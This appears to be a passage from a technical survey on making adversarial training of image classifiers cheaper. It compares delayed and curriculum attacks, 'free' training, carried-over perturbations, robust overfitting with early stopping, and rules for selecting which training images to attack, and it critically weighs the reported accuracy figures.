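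This doesn't prove that the early examples were useless. The final model had trained on examples like them, so it may have resisted them because that training worked. Runs that leave the early examples out are better evidence, and Gupta and colleagues ran those too, using this rule:

1. Train on clean images and record the average training loss of each epoch.
2. Compare it with the average over the previous W epochs.
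3. When the two differ by less than D%, switch to adversarial examples for the rest of training.

They tuned W and D by experiment. The table compares this delayed training with attacking from the start. Accuracy is in percent. The test attack has the same settings as the training attack (PGD with 10 steps at a budget of 8/255, or 40 steps at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST).

| Dataset and network | Hours, from start | Hours, delayed | Robust, from start | Robust, delayed | Clean, from start | Clean, delayed |
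|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
| MNIST, small network | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

The delay nearly halved the training time of the two larger CIFAR-10 networks. Given how long clean training takes on the same hardware, both must have switched to adversarial training at around epoch 85, a little over halfway through. On a schedule with about half as many epochs, the delay cut training time by only 28%.

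As a share of training, this delay was about twice as long as the one that lowered accuracy by up to 4 points for Kurakin and colleagues, but it didn't lower robust accuracy at the perturbation budget used in training. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Adversarial images carried only about 23% of the weight in Kurakin and colleagues' loss, and most had small perturbations, so after a long delay their model had little training left on large ones. Gupta and colleagues' models trained only on PGD examples at the full perturbation budget after the switch.

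Gupta and colleagues' results faintly hint at the same weakness. For the wide network, the delay raised accuracy by 2.0 points at a test budget of 4/255 and 1.2 points at 8/255, but lowered it by 0.2 points at 12/255. However, ResNet-18 improved at all three budgets, so the pattern may be due to chance. If attacks larger than the training budget matter, it makes sense to test against them before adopting a long delay.

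### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning is the extreme case of delaying attacks. A developer trains a model normally until it converges and only then trains it on adversarial examples. This would let people make existing models robust without retraining them from scratch.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, switching to adversarial training after the learning rate had dropped hurt both clean and robust accuracy. They explain that the lower learning rate keeps the model from adapting to the adversarial examples, and they conclude that training to full convergence before switching isn't feasible.

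Their conclusion applies to a run that keeps its original schedule. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model can raise the learning rate again, and Gupta and colleagues reset it when they switched to adversarial training in their MNIST runs. Their CIFAR-10 experiments can't separate the effects of starting from a converged model and continuing at a low learning rate.

### Raising attack strength gradually

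Delayed training jumps from no attack to the full attack. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) instead start with clean images and raise the attack strength one PGD step at a time. After each epoch, they measure the share of held-out images that the model classifies correctly under every attack used so far. If this share hasn't improved for ten epochs, they restore the best weights and add a step.

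This basic curriculum shortened training considerably but didn't make the model more robust. Cai and colleagues found that a model lost its robustness to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones, so they mixed all the strengths in each batch. When the strongest attack has seven steps, for example, one eighth of the batch is clean, one eighth has a one-step attack, and so on up to seven. Images then get an average of 3.5 attack steps, half as many as in ordinary PGD-7 training.

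Their full method also rounds each pixel value to 4 bits at test time. They report that worst-case accuracy rose from about 46% to 69% on CIFAR-10, and from about 40% to 76% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to believe for 2018, since a leading model from 2023 reaches 70.69% under AutoAttack. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels about 16 apart on the 0–255 scale, so a change of 8 can still push almost any value to a neighbouring level. But rounding has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, which can hide the model's gradients from an attack. Cai and colleagues note that others had easily broken rounding when it was used as a defence on its own.

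The number of steps is also a crude measure of strength. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, instead measure how close an attack has come to solving the inner problem. For an L-infinity budget, their criterion for an adversarial example x′ made from an image x is

$$c(x') = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)$$

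The first term is the largest gain possible within the budget if the loss were linear with gradient g. The second is the part of that gain that the current perturbation already achieves. With g = (3, −1) and a budget of 0.4, the criterion is 1.6 for no perturbation, 0.8 for (0.2, −0.2) and 0 for (0.4, −0.4). At (0.4, −0.4), no small move within the budget can raise the loss further.

Wang and colleagues found that well-converged attacks are necessary late in training. Early in training they are unnecessary and may even reduce robustness, which fits Gupta and colleagues' result. Wang and colleagues' schedule therefore tightens the convergence criterion as training progresses.

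*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) criticizes both curricula for relying on hand-tuning to decide when attacks should get harder. This criticism applies more to the second method, which needs a target value for each stage, than to Cai and colleagues' method, which uses an automatic rule but still requires choosing a waiting time. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), curricula improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness, and they save time because early attacks take fewer steps. A simple delay saves more time in those early epochs because it computes no attacks.

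### "Free" training

Ordinary PGD training computes the gradients for the pixels and for the weights in separate backward passes. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, get both kinds of gradient from the same backward pass:

1. Take a batch and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch. At the very start, this is zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
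3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Change the perturbation by ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m turns, then move to the next batch.

If the model trains on each image m times in a row, dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training.

The table shows results for a wide network on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in percent.

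| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free training produced models as robust as those from PGD-7 training and took about one seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, its models were more accurate than PGD-7 models on both clean images (62.1% against 59.9%) and attacked images (25.9% against 22.8%).

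The best m depends on the dataset. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy peaked at 43.4% with m = 4. Raising m to 8 lowered robust accuracy to 40.0% and clean accuracy from 64.4% to 58.1%. Gupta and colleagues point out that a developer may need several runs to find a good value. On CIFAR-10, seven such runs would take as long as one PGD-7 run.

Free training also produced a less robust model than PGD-2 training at a larger ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 reached 31.8% robust accuracy with free training and 36.3% with PGD-2 training, which took 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues reached 36.0% with free training by using a larger network, ResNet-152. This took about 2.4 times as long as free training on the ResNet-50, still less than PGD-2 training on the ResNet-50, but the larger network also takes more compute to run after training.

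The perturbations in free training are always slightly out of date, because each pixel gradient is computed with the weights from before the latest update. When the batch changes, the leftover perturbation was computed for different images, so it probably works more like a random start than a partly finished attack. In Wong and colleagues' one-step experiments, starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked slightly less well than a random start.

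The full-size steps may be another weakness, because each pixel value changes by exactly ε or not at all, as in plain FGSM. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) argue in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* that this covers too little of the space within the budget. When they reimplemented free training on MNIST, iterated attacks fooled the model. The CIFAR-10 results show that this doesn't happen on every dataset, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still used the method to train its robust models.

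### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

A developer can store each image's perturbation and continue the attack from it in the next epoch, instead of replaying a batch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call their version ATTA in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. ATTA relies on the model changing little between neighbouring epochs. They tested this by making adversarial examples on the models from the three previous epochs and using them to attack the current model. These examples transferred better than examples from separately trained copies of the model.

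Attacks therefore get stronger over successive epochs. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch, carried through ten epochs, reached the same loss as an ordinary 12-step attack. On MNIST, one step per epoch through 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack.

Stored perturbations stop working partly because the weights change quickly early in training. Zheng and colleagues therefore reset the perturbations to small random noise every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, but never needed to do so on MNIST. Pools of attack prompts for language models need replenishing for much the same reason.

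The second is data augmentation, which randomly shifts or flips each image before every epoch. A perturbation made for the left side of an image doesn't fit after a flip. Zheng and colleagues record each transformation and reverse it before storing the perturbation, so that it lines up with the original image. With one attack step per epoch, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.6% to 51.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 85.7%. Turning augmentation off gave only 41.6% robust accuracy.

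The next table compares ATTA with training on fresh PGD examples. The number after each method is its attack steps per epoch, and accuracy is in percent.

| Loss | Attack | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD-10 | 87.49 | 47.07 | 2,027 |
| Ordinary | ATTA-1 | 85.71 | 50.96 | 134 |
| Ordinary | ATTA-10 | 83.80 | 54.33 | 690 |
| TRADES | PGD-10 | 84.13 | 56.60 | 2,028 |
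| TRADES | ATTA-1 | 85.04 | 54.50 | 199 |
| TRADES | ATTA-3 | 84.23 | 56.36 | 320 |
| TRADES | ATTA-10 | 83.67 | 57.34 | 752 |

ATTA-1 was 15 times faster than PGD-10 with the ordinary loss, but reuse can't account for all of the speedup. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per image as PGD-10 and was still 2.9 times faster, probably because Zheng and colleagues trained it for only 40 epochs. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

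On ImageNet at 2/255, ATTA with two steps per epoch matched the robust accuracy of free training (43.5% against 43.4%) but had lower clean accuracy (60.7% against 64.4%). ATTA also stores a perturbation for every training image, while free training keeps only one batch of them. At one byte per colour value, the stored perturbations take about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and would take nearly 200 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.3 million images at the usual resolution.

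Liu and colleagues developed a similar method with one smaller step per epoch. In one setting, each step is a tenth of the budget and the perturbation resets after 20 epochs, so it can reach the full budget halfway through each cycle. On CIFAR-10, they report up to 76% less training time than with iterated attacks, with a loss of less than 3.8 points of accuracy. Lin and Liao proposed a more recent method in 2024 that also builds on perturbations from earlier epochs, according to *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026).

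### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained image classifiers get worse if they train too long, which rarely happens with ordinary ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images.

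They named this robust overfitting. It is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting and also affects models trained on multi-step attacks. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at the best point in training and averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
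| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the curves smoother and lowered the peak, but didn't prevent the decline. Larger networks had higher peaks but also declined afterwards. The perturbation budget matters more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds a much milder effect on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than at larger budgets.

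*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that a model classified correctly under PGD-20 at its peak but not at the end of training. The final model could still classify the clean versions, but it had lost the margin around them, probably by fitting noise in the training data that distorted its decision boundary. Clean accuracy can therefore stay high while robustness declines, so developers have to monitor robust accuracy separately.

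### Early stopping

Rice and colleagues' remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. They set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and attacked them during training. With a smaller network, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the run's best checkpoint. Attacking 1,000 images once per epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed for PGD training.

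They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting with the same network. Cutout hides a patch of each image, mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and a semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by another classifier.

| Method | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
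| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Semi-supervised data | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Only the extra data raised the peak by much. Robust accuracy varied widely between epochs in that run, so early stopping was still necessary to get the benefit.

Most of TRADES's apparent robustness advantage over ordinary PGD training came from when training stopped. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES beat Mądry and colleagues' PGD training by 9.6 points under PGD-20. But when Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training at its best test checkpoint, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

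The time savings from delayed training and ATTA are better supported than the robustness gains, which the same problem probably inflates. Gupta and colleagues' best model with delayed training scored 51.9% under PGD-20, almost 6 points less than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model with the same architecture. Gupta and colleagues stopped some runs early, but they based the stopping point on the loss on clean images, which can miss the point where robustness peaks. ATTA-10 beat PGD-10 by 7.3 points with the ordinary loss but by only 0.7 with TRADES, and its shorter schedule left less time for overfitting.

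### Later remedies

Later researchers tried stronger data augmentation and penalties that favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change it. Some methods remove the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA-AT, which gives the attack and the model different objectives, performs about equally well at its best and last checkpoints. But its best checkpoint is only about as robust as those of other methods, so it mainly removes the need to choose when to stop training.

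Faster optimisation doesn't stop models from losing robustness late in training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent optimiser that changes the geometry of each weight update. Muon improved robustness early and midway through training, but several runs still lost much of it by the end. The paper recommends early stopping based on robust validation accuracy.

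## Choosing which training inputs to attack

A developer who attacks only part of each batch has to decide which images to attack. Random choice needs no extra computation, so a selection rule is worth using only if it beats random choice by enough to justify the computation it adds. Most rules favour images near the model's decision boundary, on the theory that these images influence it most.

Most methods train on the images they don't select for attack unaltered, but coreset methods leave them out. A method that selects images again in every batch may eventually attack all of them, but with a subset fixed before training, the model never sees an attacked version of the rest.

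### Entropy, loss and margin

The simplest rules use only the model's output for the image itself. Write f_k(x) for the score that the model gives class k, p_k(x) for the corresponding probability, and y for the correct class. Then

$$\text{entropy:}\quad H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

$$\text{loss:}\quad \ell(x) = -\log p_y(x)$$

$$\text{margin:}\quad M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x)$$

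In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) rank images by entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Before adversarial training begins, they train an ordinary classifier and average each image's entropy over the epochs of that training. During adversarial training, they attack the images with the highest averages.

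The loss rule comes from Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*. They attack every image in the batch, pool the clean and attacked versions, and update the weights using only the highest-loss part of the pool, typically half. Because the rule selects examples after the attacks have run, it saves very little time. In their experiment, the selected examples were mostly adversarial at first and mostly clean after a few epochs.

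Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, use the margin, which is positive when the model classifies the image correctly. They turn it into a probability of attacking each image:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|M(x)| + c}, \qquad P(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. From a batch of B images, they draw ρB images with these probabilities, where ρ is the fraction of the batch to attack. For the first two epochs they draw uniformly at random, because an untrained model's margins carry little information.

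Suppose a batch contains four images and the model has only two classes. The table shows how each rule scores them.

| Image | Correct score | Wrong score | Margin | Weight | Chance of attack, one draw | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 53% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 27% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
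| 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −4.0 | 0.25 | 7% | 4.02 | 0.09 |

With an adversarial share of 25%, the margin rule attacks one image, which is the first image more than half the time. The rankings differ most for the fourth image, which the model misclassifies with high confidence. The loss rule ranks it first, and the other two rank it last. Ignoring such images makes sense if their labels are wrong or if the model can't yet classify them even without an attack, but the model may need them if they are merely hard.

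Margin sampling is also sensitive to images that lie almost exactly on the boundary. If the first image's margin were 0.01, its weight would be 100 and its chance of selection would rise to 98%.

### Gradient matching and coresets

Other rules look at how each image would change the model's weights. Ye and colleagues' second rule computes the gradient g(x) of the clean loss for each image and compares it with the batch average ḡ:

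$$w(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g(x)^\top \bar g}{\|g(x)\|\,\|\bar g\|}\right)$$

They sample images in proportion to this weight, as in the margin rule. An image whose gradient points against the average is never attacked.

This rule can select redundant images. Suppose four images have gradients (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The average is (1, 0.5), so the first two images get weights of 0.89 and the last two get 0.45. The first two match the average best, but their gradients are identical, and if only those two are attacked, the model learns nothing from the second kind of image.

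A coreset avoids this by choosing images that match the full gradient together. In the example, one image of each kind, counted twice, reproduces the total gradient of (4, 2) exactly. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a subset S of the training data V, and weights γ, that minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;-\; \sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_j+\delta_j, y_j)\Big\|$$

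They justify this goal with a bound for convex losses. If the weights stay within distance Δ of the best solution and the loss has slope at most σ, then after T updates with a suitable learning rate

$$\min_t L(\theta_t) - L(\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt T} + \frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

where Γ_t is the gradient error above at update t. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second doesn't unless the coreset matches the gradient well. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound motivates the method but guarantees nothing about it in practice.

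The procedure works as follows.

1. Run adversarial training on all the data for a warm-up period.
2. Attack the whole training set and compute each example's weight gradient. To save computation, use only the gradient for the network's last layer.
3. Use a greedy algorithm to pick a weighted subset, since finding the best subset exactly is intractable. Choosing whole batches instead of single images makes this faster.
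4. Run adversarial training on the subset alone, and return to step 2 after several epochs.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the coreset contains half the data. CRAIG and GradMatch are greedy algorithms. The test attacks resemble the ones used in training.

| Network and training | All data | CRAIG | GradMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 44.19 | 41.45 | 41.52 |
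| ResNet-18, PGD | 41.39 | 45.07 | 45.23 |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 45.08 | 43.79 | 47.83 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 45.49 | 41.78 | 42.16 |
| Same, half as many epochs | 48.86 | 48.90 | 48.98 |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points in every comparison, while robust accuracy rose in some and fell in others. The last two rows suggest that robust overfitting caused much of this variation. Halving the number of epochs raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points with all the data and by 6.8 with GradMatch. In the shorter run, the two methods differed by only 0.1 points, so a shorter run is worth trying before a coreset.

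Dolatabadi and colleagues also put the unselected images back into training without attacking them. With GradMatch on ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3% and robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 40.1%. Others had found the same trade-off when mixing clean and adversarial images.

Small coresets look worse under AutoAttack, a stricter test. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 with TRADES on 30% of CIFAR-10, choosing a new subset every 20 epochs. Robust accuracy was 49.1% with all the data, 42.2% with GradMatch, and 41.6% with a second method, which chooses the subset that gives the lowest adversarial loss on held-out images. Clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 75.7% with GradMatch and 77.6% with the second method. On CIFAR-100, training on half the data lowered robust accuracy from 23.4% to about 20.5% with either method.

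### Stability around an image

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (Gupta and Narayan, 2023) selects images to attack by altering each image in ways that take little compute and checking whether the predicted label changes. This directly tests how quickly the model's output changes near an image, which the output for the image alone doesn't show. The alterations either shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale or draw a few lines across the image. Images whose label changes go into the attacked subset, which is updated every four epochs and usually holds 30–40% of the data. One training iteration in three uses attacked images from this subset, and the others use clean images.

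On CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 4/255, their method reached 85.5% robust accuracy, compared with 86.1% for attacking every training input. Both figures are implausibly high. The N-FGSM model that Teymourian and colleagues trained at the same budget reached only 66.4% under PGD-10. The most likely explanation is a weak test attack. The experiment also did not compare the method with attacking a randomly chosen subset.

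Asante and colleagues measure stability with a continuous score instead of a changed label. Their method, AGAT, makes an altered copy T(x) of each image by flipping, shifting, reshaping or partly erasing it, and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(T(x))\|_2}{\|x - T(x)\|_2 + \eta}$$

where f(x) is the list of class scores and η is a small constant. If the scores change from (3, 1) to (1, 2) and the altered image lies at a distance of 10 from the original, s is √5/10, or about 0.22. AGAT attacks the images with the highest scores in each batch and trains on the rest unaltered. On CIFAR-10, the top 30% included images from every class.

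To motivate the score, they prove that an image can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily low loss even when the model's output changes arbitrarily fast around it. The proof uses a linear score that starts high and falls steeply. For such a score, the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the slope. An image with a margin of 10 and a slope of 100 changes class after a move of 0.1, and one with a margin of 1 and a slope of 2 changes class after a move of 0.5. The margin rule selects the second image, although the first is easier to attack.

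The same arithmetic shows a weakness in AGAT's score, which measures the slope but ignores the margin. If the first image's margin were 100, changing its class would take a move of 1, but AGAT would still attack it before the second. Dividing the margin by an estimate of the slope would better measure how close an image is to being misclassified.

Asante and colleagues also prove that s can't exceed the fastest rate of change within a neighbourhood that contains both x and T(x). A high score is therefore evidence of instability somewhere in that neighbourhood. But the neighbourhood is much larger than the attack's budget, because flipping a photograph changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. A low score is weak evidence of stability, because one random alteration can easily miss the direction in which the output changes fastest.

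### Attacking a single class

Losch and colleagues asked how much robustness a model gains on images that it never sees under attack. In subset adversarial training, they divide the training data into A and B and attack only the images in A:

$$\min_\theta \;\mathbb{E}\Big[w_A\,\mathbf{1}[x\in A]\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; w_B\,\mathbf{1}[x\in B]\,L(\theta, x, y)\Big]$$

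Both weights are 1 unless stated otherwise. Their main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-7 and an L2 budget of 0.5. They used AutoAttack both to measure robust accuracy and to choose when to stop training, which makes these results more trustworthy than most results on selecting inputs to attack.

They first attacked training examples from one class at a time. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, and attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Without adversarial training, the figure was close to zero. Full adversarial training reaches about 72% on the nine classes other than cats, so attacking only cats, a tenth of the data, produced roughly half of that robustness.

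Similarity between classes explains little of how well attacking one class protects another. Attacking only trucks gave 35% robust accuracy on cars, while attacking only cats gave 61%. Robust accuracy on trucks was 56% when only birds were attacked and 35% when only cars were. The classes that helped others most were generally those with high entropy, which on CIFAR-10 are the animals. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the hardest classes were mostly objects such as spatulas and syringes, so animals have no inherent advantage.

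The protection was stronger at an L2 budget of 0.25 and weaker at 1.0. When only cats were attacked during training, switching to the TRADES loss with β = 12 raised robust accuracy on the other classes from 37.8% to 42.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 81%.

In another experiment, Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10 and attacked only that class. When that class contained 2,500 images of rodents, less than 5% of the training data, the model reached 33.3% robust accuracy on the original ten classes. This could help a developer who can't attack the original data, though attacking only the cat images worked better.

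In experiments with several attacked classes, choosing the hardest classes first worked better than choosing at random on CIFAR-10 until eight of the ten classes were attacked. The advantage was slight on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-200 random choice did as well as the best ranking.

### Attacking half of the images

Choosing individual images works better than choosing whole classes. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 when Losch and colleagues attacked the images with the highest entropy first. Accuracy is in percent.

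| Images attacked | Share of data | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 52.1 | 91.9 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 59.1 | 91.2 |
| 15,000 | 30% | 63.3 | 90.5 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| 40,000 | 80% | 68.7 | 89.4 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 69.0 | 89.2 |

Attacking half the training images gave 96% of the robust accuracy achieved by attacking all of them. Attacking a tenth gave three-quarters of that robust accuracy, with 2.7 points more clean accuracy. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

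Attacking random subsets worked about as well as attacking the hardest images on all three datasets and at every subset size, including only 5,000 images. Attacking the easiest images first produced much less robustness but preserved more clean accuracy. Losch and colleagues now suspect that variety in the attacked images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary, which they had expected to matter most. That would explain why random subsets do well, since they sample every part of the data.

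The result probably isn't due to a poor measure of difficulty, since two alternatives to entropy performed similarly on CIFAR-100. One measures how much an image's gradient varies during training, and the other uses the signed variance of the model's predictions. With 5,000 attacked images, robust accuracy was 21.0% for entropy and 21.9% and 22.3% for the alternatives. With 25,000, all three were between 38.0% and 38.8%.

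Attacking only hard images can also make training fail. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the hardest 10% of images under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell to 0% on both CIFAR datasets. They compare this to catastrophic overfitting, although they trained with a multi-step attack. Taking ten smaller steps instead of seven reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Attacking the easiest images or random subsets of the same size didn't cause the failure.

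### Weighting the attacked images for new tasks

Developers often train a network on one dataset and reuse its features for another task. Losch and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to the new task when only some of the original training inputs were attacked. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze its features, and trained a small new classifier on CIFAR-10.

With equal weights, robustness transferred poorly when few classes were attacked, because clean images dominated the loss. The paper also tested two other settings that depend on the ratio of unattacked to attacked data. The table shows what these settings mean when 10 or 90 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes are attacked.

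| Weighting | w_A, 10 classes | Attacked share of total weight | w_A, 90 classes | Attacked share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 10% | 1 | 90% |
| Balanced | 9 | 50% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Emphasised | 18 | 67% | 1.11 | 91% |

With 10 classes under attack, balancing the weights raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%. But balancing gives the attacked images half the total weight no matter how many there are, so the model never matched full adversarial training, even as the subset grew. Emphasising the attacked images transferred best.

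The emphasis lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the unattacked classes of the original task. It therefore suits a developer who wants reusable features and will replace the classifier anyway.

With emphasised weights, attacking 30% of the source images came close to full adversarial training on the new task. This held for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from ImageNet-200 to two smaller datasets, Caltech-256 (general objects) and Flowers-102. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to SVHN (photographed house numbers), attacking 5,000 images matched full adversarial training, and attacking 15,000 slightly beat it (about 22% against 20%). Single-step attacks gave similar results. The hardest images again transferred better than the easiest, but random subsets were competitive throughout and consistently better than subsets chosen by entropy on Flowers-102.

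### Two results for the margin rule

Contrary to Losch and colleagues, Ye and colleagues report a large advantage for informed selection. When they attacked 25% of each batch on CIFAR-10, the margin rule beat random selection by 10 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when Asante and colleagues later reran the margin rule as a baseline for AGAT, attacking 20% of each batch. The table shows Ye and colleagues' results in the 25% columns and Asante and colleagues' in the 20% columns, all in percent.

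| Training | Clean, 25% | PGD-40, 25% | Clean, 20% | PGD-50, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27 | 11.55 | 83.46 | 0.00 |
| Every image attacked | 78.73 | 38.02 | 73.87 | 36.09 |
| Random selection | 71.28 | 30.23 | 71.44 | 31.95 |
| Margin | 79.32 | 40.25 | 73.56 | 31.92 |
| Gradient matching | 73.48 | 32.19 | – | – |
| Loss | – | – | 44.66 | 29.52 |
| Local stability (AGAT) | – | – | 74.40 | 38.49 |

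The difference in adversarial share can't explain the discrepancy, since the margin rule scored 31.46% when Asante and colleagues raised the share to 30%. A difference that affects all methods alike, such as the network or the length of training, can't explain it either, because the two papers' margin results differ by more than 8 points, while their results for random selection and for attacking every image agree to within 2 points.

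The remaining explanations are chance or some detail of how each group implemented the rule. Ye and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, so their 40.25% could come from one unusually good run, although 10 points is a lot to attribute to chance. Asante and colleagues averaged three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the margin rule.

The loss could be one such detail. Ye and colleagues average the loss over the attacked images and add λ times the average clean loss over the whole batch. With λ = 1, the attacked images get half the weight, however few there are. AGAT's loss counts each image once, so with λ = 1, attacking 20% of the images gives them 20% of the weight. If the rerun trained the margin baseline with AGAT's loss, it tested a weaker version of Ye and colleagues' method. But the same change should also have hurt random selection, and it didn't.

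Asante and colleagues' results on other datasets don't support the margin rule either. The next table gives accuracy under PGD-50, in percent, with 20% of each batch attacked. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Every image | Random | Margin | Loss | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86 | 91.82 | 91.60 | 89.19 | 93.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09 | 31.95 | 31.92 | 29.52 | 38.49 |
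| CIFAR-100 | 14.21 | 10.22 | 12.83 | 13.21 | 18.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81 | 8.79 | 5.85 | 7.72 | 12.90 |

The margin and loss rules beat random selection only on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, the margin rule was 3 points worse than random selection. AGAT beat random selection on all four datasets, by 1.7 to 8 points, and on three of them it also beat attacking every image.

### Weak baselines and weak tests

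AGAT's lead is unconvincing because its baselines score far below standard results. Asante and colleagues' model trained with every image attacked scored 36.1% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' ordinary TRADES model, which is of similar size, scored 51.8% under a stronger version of the same test, with ten restarts. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD model, also a small network, reached 53.3%.

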